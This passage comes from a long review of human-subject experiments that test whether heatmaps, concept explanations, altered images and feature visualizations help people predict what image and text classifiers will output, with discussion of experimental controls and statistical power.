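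**People guess the true label.** Suppose a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies is right 90% of the time. Someone who can tell the animals apart, and always answers with the true one, will correctly predict its output on 90% of photographs without understanding anything about it. An explanation could hardly improve on that score, and a researcher who saw only the score might think people understood the classifier very well.

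The control is to pick test items so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. In general, if the model is right on a share a of the items and a participant names the true label with probability q, regardless of whether the model is right, the two match with probability

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

in a two-class task. The second term is there because two wrong answers also match when there are only two classes. With a = 0.9 and q = 1 the result is 90%. With a = 0.5 it is 50% whatever q is, so knowing about animals no longer helps. With ten classes, the animal expert still gets 50% on a balanced set, but someone guessing at random gets only about 10%, so 50% no longer means that a participant did no better than chance.

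A balanced test set no longer resembles the inputs that users will meet, and participants must be told about the balancing or they will reasonably assume that the model is usually right. Some researchers report two numbers instead. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which had people identify birds, reports how often they matched the model separately from how often they picked the right bird. The worry that people will answer from their own knowledge is realistic. In *ProtoTEx* (2022), people judged the model's decision correctly 57% of the time when the model was right and 43% when it was wrong. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem with their artificial curves, about which nobody has prior knowledge.

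**People learn from repetition.** Participants who take a test, read explanations and take the test again may improve because they have had more practice or a second look at the examples, as Ribeiro and colleagues' students may have. To control for this, researchers can have another group go through both rounds without explanations. They can also assign each group to only one condition, as slightly over 55% of the studies in Rong and colleagues' review did. This removes the repetition, but the study needs more participants because the groups being compared contain different people.

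Having a heatmap to look at may lead people to spend longer on each photograph and notice more, whatever the heatmap shows. A placebo heatmap should have the same effect, so any further gain from the real one probably comes from its information about the model. The study still needs a group without explanations, because a placebo can mislead people, and a real explanation might beat the placebo but be no better than no explanation.

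Participants may also ignore the explanation. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) made people press a button to reveal each one, so the researchers could tell who had looked. But people can look at an explanation without using it. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of their 200 participants described only the heatmap and not the curve underneath.

**People skip the hard items.** Some explanations apply only to certain inputs. If participants can decline to answer, a method might look good because they answered only where it applied. In *ProtoTEx*, people judged the model correctly 50% of the time after seeing the training examples it had relied on, and 43.3% after seeing random ones. But they couldn't make a prediction in 8% of cases with the relied-on examples and 23.3% with the random ones. If all of these percentages are shares of all trials, the people who did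 answer were right about 54% of the time with the relied-on examples and 56% with the random ones, so the advantage disappears. Making everyone answer every item avoids the ambiguity.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal ran the first simulation tests to combine four of these controls. They tested people on different inputs from the ones that had been explained, compared explained examples with the same examples without explanations, balanced right and wrong outputs, and required an answer to every item.

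Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would call an excerpt from a film review positive or negative. Others predicted whether a different network, given a table of facts about a person, would put that person's income above $50,000. Each student learned one of five explanation methods:

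- LIME listed five words or table entries with weights for how much each counted towards the output.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as "the review contains the word *bittersweet*", under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- Prototype showed the most similar typical case, along with the features that made it similar. (This method is itself a classifier, so it doesn't explain an existing one.)
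- Composite combined all four.

The forward test had four stages:

1. Students studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They completed the whole set first without explanations and then with them. Ten students returned to learn a second explanation method on the other kind of data. In all, there were 39 tests and 2,166 responses, or only about four tests for each combination of method and data.

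The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once students had explanations, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. It counts every response twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
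| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero: those for LIME's 11-point gain on tabular data and Prototype's 9.5-point gain in counterfactual tests. If none of the methods had an effect, you would still expect about one interval in 20 to exclude zero by chance. The other 18 results don't show that the explanations were useless. For example, Composite on text might have raised accuracy by 15 points or lowered it by 7.

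Before they saw any explanation, students already averaged about 63% on text and 71% on tabular data, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Much of their later success was therefore not due to the explanations.

Practice may account for some of the improvement in the second round, because the students saw the examples again and answered the same questions a second time, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement can come only from the explanations is therefore slightly too strong. Still, practice probably doesn't explain LIME's whole gain, since Composite's users had the same practice and barely improved on the same data.

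One counterfactual item shows how an explanation can help people predict a model's output. The model had rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words, but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had marked as the words that counted for the positive output. The output stayed positive. Five of six answers were correct with LIME or Prototype explanations, compared with three of six without them.

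Anchor's "bittersweet" rule shows how an explanation can fail. The rule covered only reviews that contained that word. When the edited review replaced it with "teary", the rule no longer applied, so students learned nothing from it about the edited review.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings. But when Hase and Bansal compared the ratings with the answers in the counterfactual test, they found no evidence that a higher rating went with a correct prediction. On text, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was about the same. They point out that this doesn't prove that ratings and accuracy are unrelated. (Later experiments have also found gaps between how people rate explanations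 and what they can do with them.)

### Why small studies can't rank similar methods

LIME is not clearly the best of the five methods for tabular data. It leads Anchor by about 6 points, but a difference between two methods is less certain than either method's own result, and combining the two margins gives an uncertainty of about 12 points either way. Even LIME's 11-point lead over Composite could be chance.

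Suppose people who use one method predict a model with 70% accuracy, and people who use another reach 75%. How many answers would a researcher need to tell the methods apart? The standard approximation for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in 20 when the methods are equally good. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Filling in the accuracies gives

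n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

answers per group, or 2,500 in total. If the difference were only 2.5 points, each group would need over 5,000. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 responses for each estimate in the table.

The formula also assumes that all answers are independent. In practice each person gives many answers, and these are correlated because someone who has understood the model will get most of them right. If each person gives m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, n must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

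This factor was about 5.3 in one of Baer and colleagues' groups, where people made 20 predictions each and averaged 69%. If they had all been equally good, luck would have spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 10.3 points. The actual standard deviation was 23.7 points, because some people had worked out the rule and others were guessing. The factor is the square of the ratio between the two, (23.7 / 10.3)². Multiplying the 1,250 answers by it gives about 6,600, or 330 people per group. In another group, where nearly everyone was guessing, the factor was only about 1.25.

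Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which they expected to be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. When two of their groups differed by 6.6 points, the result was inconclusive.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. If LIME's true gain on tabular data was 5 points, Hase and Bansal's margin of error of 8.8 points would have given them roughly a one-in-five chance of a significant result, and any significant gain they found would have been an overestimate. The 11-point gain they reported may therefore be too high. Card and colleagues recommend estimating a study's power before collecting data. They do this by simulating the experiment many times with a plausible effect and counting how often the test detects it.

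Testing the same people with and without explanations requires fewer participants because it cancels out differences in ability, but the researcher then has to account for the effects of repetition. A small study can detect a large effect, such as a rise from 55% to 80%. If two methods differ by only a few percentage points, most user studies are far too small to show which is better.

### Is predicting the same as understanding?

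Colin and colleagues say we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output correctly. Baer and colleagues tested this by also asking people what pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 51 people given fully accurate heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly. Only 12 of those 23 described the right pattern, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported none.

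Some of the 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since a shape on an abstract curve is hard to describe. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the example of a child who can tell new dogs from new cats but can't say how. The child plausibly still understands something about them. On this account, people understand a system if they can predict its behavior from an internal model that tracks its important features, rather than just by luck or memory. But others may have learned a trick for reading the heatmap that would fail on different curves.

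*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) distinguishes competence, which is what someone succeeds in doing, from understanding, which is how their mind is organized. People who understand something can be expected to cope with unfamiliar cases, and people who succeed only in routine conditions probably don't understand it. This suggests that simulation tests should include cases where likely misunderstandings lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a classifier uses snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. If every wolf in the test stands in snow and no husky does, a participant who thinks the classifier looks at ears will still predict every label correctly. Adding wolves on grass and huskies in snow would expose the mistake.

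Some philosophers would set a stricter standard. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes the traditional view that only true explanations can provide understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary punctuation heatmap would fail that standard, however helpful it was. The paper reports no consensus on which view suits AI explanations.

Researchers can test for understanding without first settling what it is. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) treats understanding as six groups of abilities: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. The abilities a person needs depend on what they want the explanation for.

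On this view, a simulation test measures one ability, and researchers should say so. Baer and colleagues argue that passing one is at least a minimum requirement, because explanations that don't help people predict a simple model under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That seems right for most purposes, but there are exceptions. For example, an explanation might show a rejected job applicant that an AI system misread their degree. The applicant could then successfully contest the decision without being able to predict the system's decisions about anyone else.

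### Who should take part

The participants should resemble the people the claim is about. Online volunteers are suitable for testing whether ordinary users can learn to predict a classifier, but not for testing a claim about radiologists, because experts bring different knowledge to the same explanation. Rong and colleagues cite a study in which explanations improved novices' performance but lowered experts'.

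However, experts are hard to recruit. The review includes one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists, while some studies of laypeople had over 1,000 participants. Five radiologists are too few to show that one heatmap method beats another by five points, but they can point out that a heatmap is confusing or marks the wrong organ, which is useful to know before a larger study. Radiologists also know the true labels better than students do, so a simulation test with them needs balanced outputs even more.

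Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels suggest using laypeople for large experiments on general questions, such as how much of an explanation someone can absorb in ten seconds, and having the few available experts test the most promising methods on their own task. Hase and Bansal's students were somewhere between laypeople and experts. They had enough training to follow explanations full of weights and probabilities, and Hase and Bansal screened out two who scored poorly on a check of whether they understood their method and the test. The screening was sensible for an experiment on whether explanations can work at all, but it means that the 11-point gain was measured only in people who had already shown that they could read the explanations.

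## Do heatmaps, concepts and altered images help people predict an image classifier?

Heatmaps, concepts and altered images sometimes help people predict an image classifier's output, mainly when the classifier relies on something that is easy to see once pointed out, such as the snow behind a wolf. The first experiments were less encouraging.

### Early tests

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) asked people to predict how a model would answer questions about photographs. Participants predicted either whether its answer would be correct or which of 1,000 possible answers it would give. The model had quirks, such as tending to name one of a picture's dominant colours when asked the colour of the grass in a picture that had none.

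*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reported results for 280 online workers. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Workers who learned the model's real answer after each practice guess later predicted its exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for workers who got no feedback. The explanations tested were two kinds of heatmap and a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. They made no significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers piloted the task on themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

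The heatmaps did contain useful information. A small neural network given the question and a GradCAM heatmap predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and ordinary image features. But those networks had trained on far more than 50 examples, and people may have seen too few heatmaps to learn what a bad one looked like.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a small benefit from heatmaps. Its 64 participants predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones along with the network's outputs, and half the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12. Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045, barely significant).

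Neither score is good. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants did worst on the eight photographs that the network got wrong, because they usually expected it to be right.

The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants listed features that they thought the network used. Among those who had seen heatmaps, 84% of the listed features were things a heatmap could mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among those who had not. People with heatmaps said less about things like the background and image quality. That would be an improvement only if such things didn't matter to the network. A heatmap can't show the effect of overall contrast, for example, because contrast doesn't belong to any particular pixel.

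### Six heatmap methods on three tasks

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their screening, which included a practice round on reading heatmaps. Each participant did one of three tasks:

- **Wolves and huskies.** The classifier relied on the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, and the participant had to discover this bias.
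- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families that laypeople don't know and can't tell apart by the leaf's outline. The participant had to pick up its strategy, which probably involved the veins or the leaf's edge.
- **Foxes.** A standard network often confused red foxes with kit foxes, two of the categories in ImageNet. The participant had to work out when it would go wrong.

In the wolf and fox tasks, half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so recognizing the animal did not help participants predict them. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new photographs without explanations. Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. While studying, six groups saw heatmaps from different methods, and one saw no explanations. The last group saw a placebo heatmap, which marked the eye-catching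 parts of each photograph without using the classifier.

Five of the methods use gradients: GradCAM, the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over several noisy copies of the photograph. Occlusion covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how much the output changes.

Colin and colleagues summarize the results in a Utility score:

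Utility = (accuracy of people who studied with explanations) / (accuracy of people who studied without them)

They compute the ratio for each session and combine the three sessions. On the wolf task, people with GradCAM scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, an average of 82.5%. People without explanations scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. Dividing 82.5 by 61.6 gives a Utility of about 1.34, where 1 means the explanations made no difference.

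Bold scores in this table were significantly better than those with no explanation. The last row gives the Utility of a perfect explanation, which would let people predict every output.

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
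| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Highest possible score | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

The highest possible Utility score differs between tasks because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so comparing scores across tasks is misleading. On leaves, people already averaged 75.2% without explanations, so even a perfect explanation would score only 100 / 75.2 = 1.33, slightly less than the 1.34 GradCAM scored on wolves. The gap between GradCAM's score on wolves and SmoothGrad's 1.13 on leaves exaggerates how much more the heatmaps helped with wolves. GradCAM eliminated 54% of the errors that people made without explanations, and SmoothGrad eliminated about 40%.

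A ceiling effect can't explain the result for foxes. People without explanations were right only 60% of the time, which left more room for improvement than in either of the other tasks, yet none of the six methods improved on it. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a gain of five points, though probably not one as large as GradCAM's 21 points on wolves.

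People who had the placebo did no better on wolves than people with no explanation, so the gains from GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

No single method was best throughout. The plain gradient barely helped with wolves but was among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features. The plain gradient tends to break a large important area, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks, which readers may take for many small clues. Veins and leaf edges are already small, so the specks are less misleading. If this is right, someone choosing a heatmap method would need to know roughly what the classifier uses before seeing any heatmaps.

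### "Where" and "what"

Colin and colleagues argue that heatmaps failed on foxes because a heatmap shows *where* the important pixels are, but not *what* about them matters. With wolves, the location is nearly enough, because once you know that the background matters, you can see that some backgrounds are snow and others are grass. With foxes, a heatmap might mark the ears of both species without showing whether the classifier responds to their width, their length or how pointed they are, so you can't predict its output for the next fox.

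To test this, Colin and colleagues compared the regions that each method marked in the two categories, using LPIPS, a measure that approximates human judgments of similarity. The more alike the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped. For foxes, each method marked very similar regions in the two categories.

They also tested two other explanations for the failure. One was that the fox heatmaps were too complicated, which they measured by how well the images compressed. Simpler heatmaps did go with higher Utility on wolves, but the fox heatmaps weren't unusually complicated. The other was that the fox heatmaps were unfaithful. They scored faithfulness by removing the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's score fell. The fox heatmaps did not stand out on this measure either. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had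 the best faithfulness scores. So these scores did not predict Utility, and the relation may even have been slightly negative. (Existing methods differ in many ways besides faithfulness, so this doesn't show what would happen if faithfulness alone changed.)

The similarity result fits the "where and what" account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the 18 combinations of method and task cover only three tasks. The fox task also differs from the other two in more than how alike the marked regions are. For example, the network made mistakes on these foxes, and the mistakes may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs. In that case, no explanation of single outputs would have helped much.

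A better test is to give people the missing "what" information and see whether they improve. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, a team that overlaps with Colin and colleagues, built a concept-based method for this purpose. It works like this:

1. Collect images to which the classifier gives the same label, and cut them into smaller crops.
2. Run the crops through part of the network and write their activations in a table A, with one row per crop.
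3. Find two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and whose product UWᵀ is as close to A as possible. Each column of W is a pattern of activations, called a concept, and U records how strongly each crop shows it.
4. Weaken the concepts by random amounts and measure how much the output varies, which shows how important each concept is.
5. Show the reader the crops that express each important concept most strongly, with a separate heatmap for each concept.

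Fel and colleagues describe a network that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks parts of the picture but leaves the reader puzzled. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which looked like dirt and ski trousers. People often wear ski trousers when they shovel snow, so the mistake starts to make sense.

On Colin and colleagues' three tasks, CRAFT had a Utility of 1.53 for wolves, 1.15 for leaves and 0.87 for foxes. The wolf result is impressive, since participants answered correctly about 94% of the time. When participants saw the crops without the heatmaps, the score was 1.38, about the same as GradCAM's 1.34. That suggests "where" and "what" information are more useful together than separately.

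But the fox result counts against this account, because the lack of "what" information was supposed to be the problem there, and adding it didn't help at all. It helped most with wolves, where heatmaps already worked well. Perhaps CRAFT's crops still weren't specific enough, since a crop of a fox's ear, like a heatmap, doesn't show which property of the ear matters. Or perhaps the classifier's behaviour on these foxes was too irregular to learn. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

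### Made-up animals with known biases

In most such experiments, nobody knows exactly what rule the classifier follows. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, built a classifier whose behaviour they could measure. They wrote a program that draws two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has one pair of legs tucked in, while Stretchy has that pair stretched out. In pictures where the legs were hard to judge, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Where the legs were easy to judge, Peekies were made mostly of cubes and Stretchies mostly of rounded blocks.

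The program can change one attribute at a time, so Sixt and colleagues could see what the trained classifier relied on. Its output flipped 42% of the time when the legs moved, 7% when the colour changed and 4% when the blocks' shape changed. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of outputs, but in no consistent direction, so the correct answer was that the background was irrelevant.

The study recruited 240 people and kept the answers of 192. Each participant saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. This is a fault-finding task, not a simulation test. Random answers would be right half the time.

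The baseline group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's output, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy".

Another group saw counterfactual explanations in the form of altered images. The classifier converts a picture into a list of numbers z and computes the score w·z + b. Unlike most classifiers, it can also convert any such list back into a picture. Adding αw to z changes the score by exactly α(w·w). Converting the new list back into a picture shows what the animal would look like if the classifier were more confident that it was a Stretchy. Each participant saw rows of these pictures, in which an animal gradually changed from one type to the other.

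The third group saw concept-based explanations, which consisted of example pictures with highlighted regions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Altered images | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

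The altered images did not significantly beat the sorted pictures overall (p = 0.441), but they weren't useless. They helped people notice that the legs and colour mattered, and misled some people about the background. The background had changed very slightly in the altered images. Twelve participants noticed the change and took it as a sign that the background was relevant. A method that kept irrelevant attributes completely fixed might therefore beat the baseline. (Sixt and colleagues had planned the overall comparison in advance but not the comparisons for single attributes, so the latter are less certain.)

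The concept group did worse than chance. An animal's colour, its block shape and the position of its legs all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them matters. One participant complained that the whole animal was highlighted in every picture. Although these explanations were called "concepts", they mostly gave people "where" information. They may also have been poor examples of concept explanations, because the concepts were only weakly correlated with the classifier's output.

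Part of the difficulty was that many participants in all three groups expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture, so they dismissed colour if they saw even one blue Stretchy. Most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. An explanation of a classifier that relies on tendencies may have to include a warning that exceptions are normal.

Sixt and colleagues' baseline was also harder to beat than Colin and colleagues'. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study saw five labelled photographs at a time, while those in Sixt and colleagues' saw a grid of 50 pictures arranged by how confident the classifier was. Anyone who can run a classifier can make such a grid. A method that beats a few labelled photographs might still be no better than the grid, and nobody has checked this for most methods.

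### Have newer explanations changed the pattern?

Human studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that heatmaps, concepts and altered images don't help people much in predicting an image classifier's output. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, using Colin and colleagues' test with 465 participants. Its method first finds a small set of units that is enough to reproduce the classifier's output. It then blurs parts of the image until a chosen unit's activation falls below a threshold, and highlights the part that caused the drop when blurred. The highlighted region therefore has a tested effect on the unit, which an ordinary heatmap doesn't guarantee.

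VisionLogic had a Utility of 1.25 for wolves, significantly better than no explanation. For foxes it scored 0.98, so again no method beat the baseline. Geng and colleagues replaced the leaves with otters and beavers, where VisionLogic scored 1.10. The highest possible score there was 1.12, because people without explanations were already right 89% of the time. People using VisionLogic made about 83% fewer errors than people without explanations on otters and beavers, compared with 54% fewer on wolves, even though Utility was higher for wolves. Geng and colleagues report that VisionLogic significantly beat two older concept-based methods on the otter task, but they don't report a significant gain over the baseline.

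One of those older methods was CRAFT. Its Utility for wolves was 0.89, which means that people who had it were less accurate than people with no explanation. Fel and colleagues had reported 1.53. This wasn't an exact replication, because the two teams used different participants and adapted versions of the tasks, and the baseline for foxes was 86% in the newer study and 60% in the older one. Still, a method that makes a classifier predictable should work despite such changes. In both studies, the best method on wolves was the one that the researchers had just invented. They may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, so other researchers now need to test VisionLogic.

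In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared the heatmap methods GradCAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, none of which was their own. Nearly all of the 166 participants were graduates in information technology. For each of 12 categories, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps. They then estimated what percentage of the category's photographs the classifier classified correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

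GradCAM users made the most accurate estimates, which were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. They also made wrong predictions about single photographs 37% of the time, compared with about 39% and 40%, though only the difference from LIME was significant. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the heatmaps or satisfaction with them.

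These differences are small, and the study had no group without heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network, so those heatmaps can't show much about what a network has learned. Yet people who used them did about as well as people who used LIME. Perhaps both groups were mostly judging how difficult the photographs looked, which they could have done without heatmaps.

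Many other new methods come with user studies that don't test prediction. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 participants judged whether a heatmap covered a real part of a named object, such as the tyres of a car. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged how interpretable groups of images looked, with and without heatmaps. *SketchXplain* (2026) explains an output with a line drawing, and its timed study measured whether people could recall the relevant concepts and infer the classifier's label from the drawing. This shows the drawing is readable, but people can read it without learning what the classifier would do with another photograph.

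*Concepts from Representations* (2026) asked volunteers how far they agreed that there was "a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction". In one example, the classifier had labelled a photograph "lorikeet", and the explanation mentioned brightly coloured plumage. People will probably agree because lorikeets do have bright plumage, but they can't tell from one photograph whether the classifier used the plumage, the beak or the branch the bird was sitting on.

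## Do pictures of what a network unit responds to help, and are newer models easier to understand?

People are better at predicting what a network unit will respond to when they have seen pictures that activate it. But the synthetic images that researchers spent years refining help less than ordinary photographs, and newer image models are no easier to understand in this way than much older ones. These findings come from a single human test that researchers have reused since 2020 with different explanation methods, models and levels of difficulty. Few other lines of research on AI explanations show so clearly whether the field has made progress.

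### Computing a picture for a unit

In most of these experiments a unit is one channel of an image network, which is a grid of numbers that the network gets by looking for the same small pattern at every position in the image. The unit's activation a(x) for an image x is the average of that grid. To make a feature visualization, a program starts with random noise and repeats one step many times:

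x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here ∂a/∂x is the gradient of the activation and η is a small step size, so each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the unit's activation. Researchers often generate nine images together and add a term that rewards differences among them, because one unit may respond to several things.

Photographs that activate a unit can be ambiguous, since a photograph of a wolf often also shows snow. A synthetic image is meant to avoid this by containing only what activates the unit. However, people chose the tricks that make these images legible, such as shifting and rotating them between steps of the process that generates them, so an image may look convincing partly because of the tricks. Researchers published the first such images in 2009 and the most popular version of the method in 2017, apparently without measuring how well the images helped anyone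 predict a unit's responses.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, made that measurement. In the standard version of their task, a participant sees three things:

- on one side, nine reference images that activate a unit strongly
- on the other side, nine reference images that activate it as little as possible
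- in the middle, two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range

The participant tries to pick the photograph that strongly activates the unit, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is a forward simulation test in which people predict a unit's response instead of the model's output. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could to find the most the images could help.

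Borowski and colleagues used Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), the network on which researchers had developed the popular version of feature visualization. Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and close to 50% of the time with no references, so the synthetic images do carry information. But they were right 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also felt more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images.

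The result is more reliable than a group of only ten people might suggest. The margins of error were only about four points for synthetic images and two for photographs, and a second experiment with 23 people gave the same ordering. That experiment also found no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew about image networks or feature visualization (p = 0.44), though with so few people it could have missed a modest one. Both groups did better with photographs, so a lack of expertise doesn't seem to be the only reason the synthetic images helped less.

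Photographs still led to better scores than feature visualizations when the units were hand-picked for being easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues tested such units because publications on feature visualization tend to show attractive examples, so randomly chosen units might have put the method at a disadvantage. Scores were slightly higher for the hand-picked units than for the random ones, but the difference was not significant.

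The number of pictures mattered more. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Many publications show only a single synthetic image beside a unit's name, so their readers may understand the unit much less well than the 82% suggests.

These results fit Leavitt and Morcos's warning that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a unit. But the task may have favoured photographs, because the new images were both photographs too, and a participant could match dogs with dogs without knowing what about a dog activated the unit. Synthetic images are supposed to be good at separating what activates a unit from whatever accompanies it, but this task barely requires that.

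### Covering part of a photograph

A follow-up experiment does require it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), the two new images are copies of the same photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part. The participant chooses the copy that activates the unit more.

Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so someone who thinks the unit responds to whole faces will still do very well at choosing whether a photograph of a dog or one of a bridge activates it more. A harder test uses two copies of the dog photograph, one with the eyes covered and the other with the ears covered. Both copies show a dog, so the participant has to know which part of the image produces the activation. Covering the eyes is an intervention, and people who understand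 a cause should be able to say what happens when someone intervenes on it.

To place the patches, a program tried every possible position in a strongly activating photograph. It kept the position that lowered the activation most and the one that left it highest. Participants were online workers, 50 in each of five groups, who made 18 choices each:

| Reference images | What participants saw |
|---|---|
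| Synthetic | nine feature visualizations |
| Photographs | nine strongly activating photographs |
| Mixed | five photographs and four feature visualizations |
| Blurred | photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch |
| None | only the two covered copies |

Participants without references were right 60% of the time, while those with references averaged about 67%, whichever kind they had. The pictures helped a little, but synthetic images had no detectable advantage, even though the task should have suited their supposed strength. Even the blurred photographs, which directly marked the decisive patch, did no better than the other references.

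Participants scored 60% without any references, which shows how much people can guess. Someone who assumes that units respond to objects will choose the copy in which the main object is easier to see, and will often be right. Participants got the other 40% wrong, and the pictures removed only about a sixth of those errors. Inattention by online workers doesn't seem to explain this, because the two lead authors scored in the same range on the same test.

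Newer synthetic images do somewhat better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same covering task with 174 people and a newer method called MACO. Participants who saw images from either of two versions of MACO were significantly more likely to choose correctly than those who saw images from the 2017 method. A fourth group saw no images. This is real progress over the old method, but the experiment had no group that saw photographs, the baseline that the old method had failed to beat. *VITAL* (2025) also used the covering task to compare methods of feature visualization. It is encouraging that researchers now test newer methods on a task that the methods' inventors didn't design.

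### Nine models from different years

If the pictures have limits, the cause may be the models themselves, and in 2023 there were reasons to hope that newer models would be easier to understand. Models trained on more data had started to make more human-like decisions, which might mean that they used more human-like features. Larger models also have more units, so each unit might not have to respond to several unrelated things.

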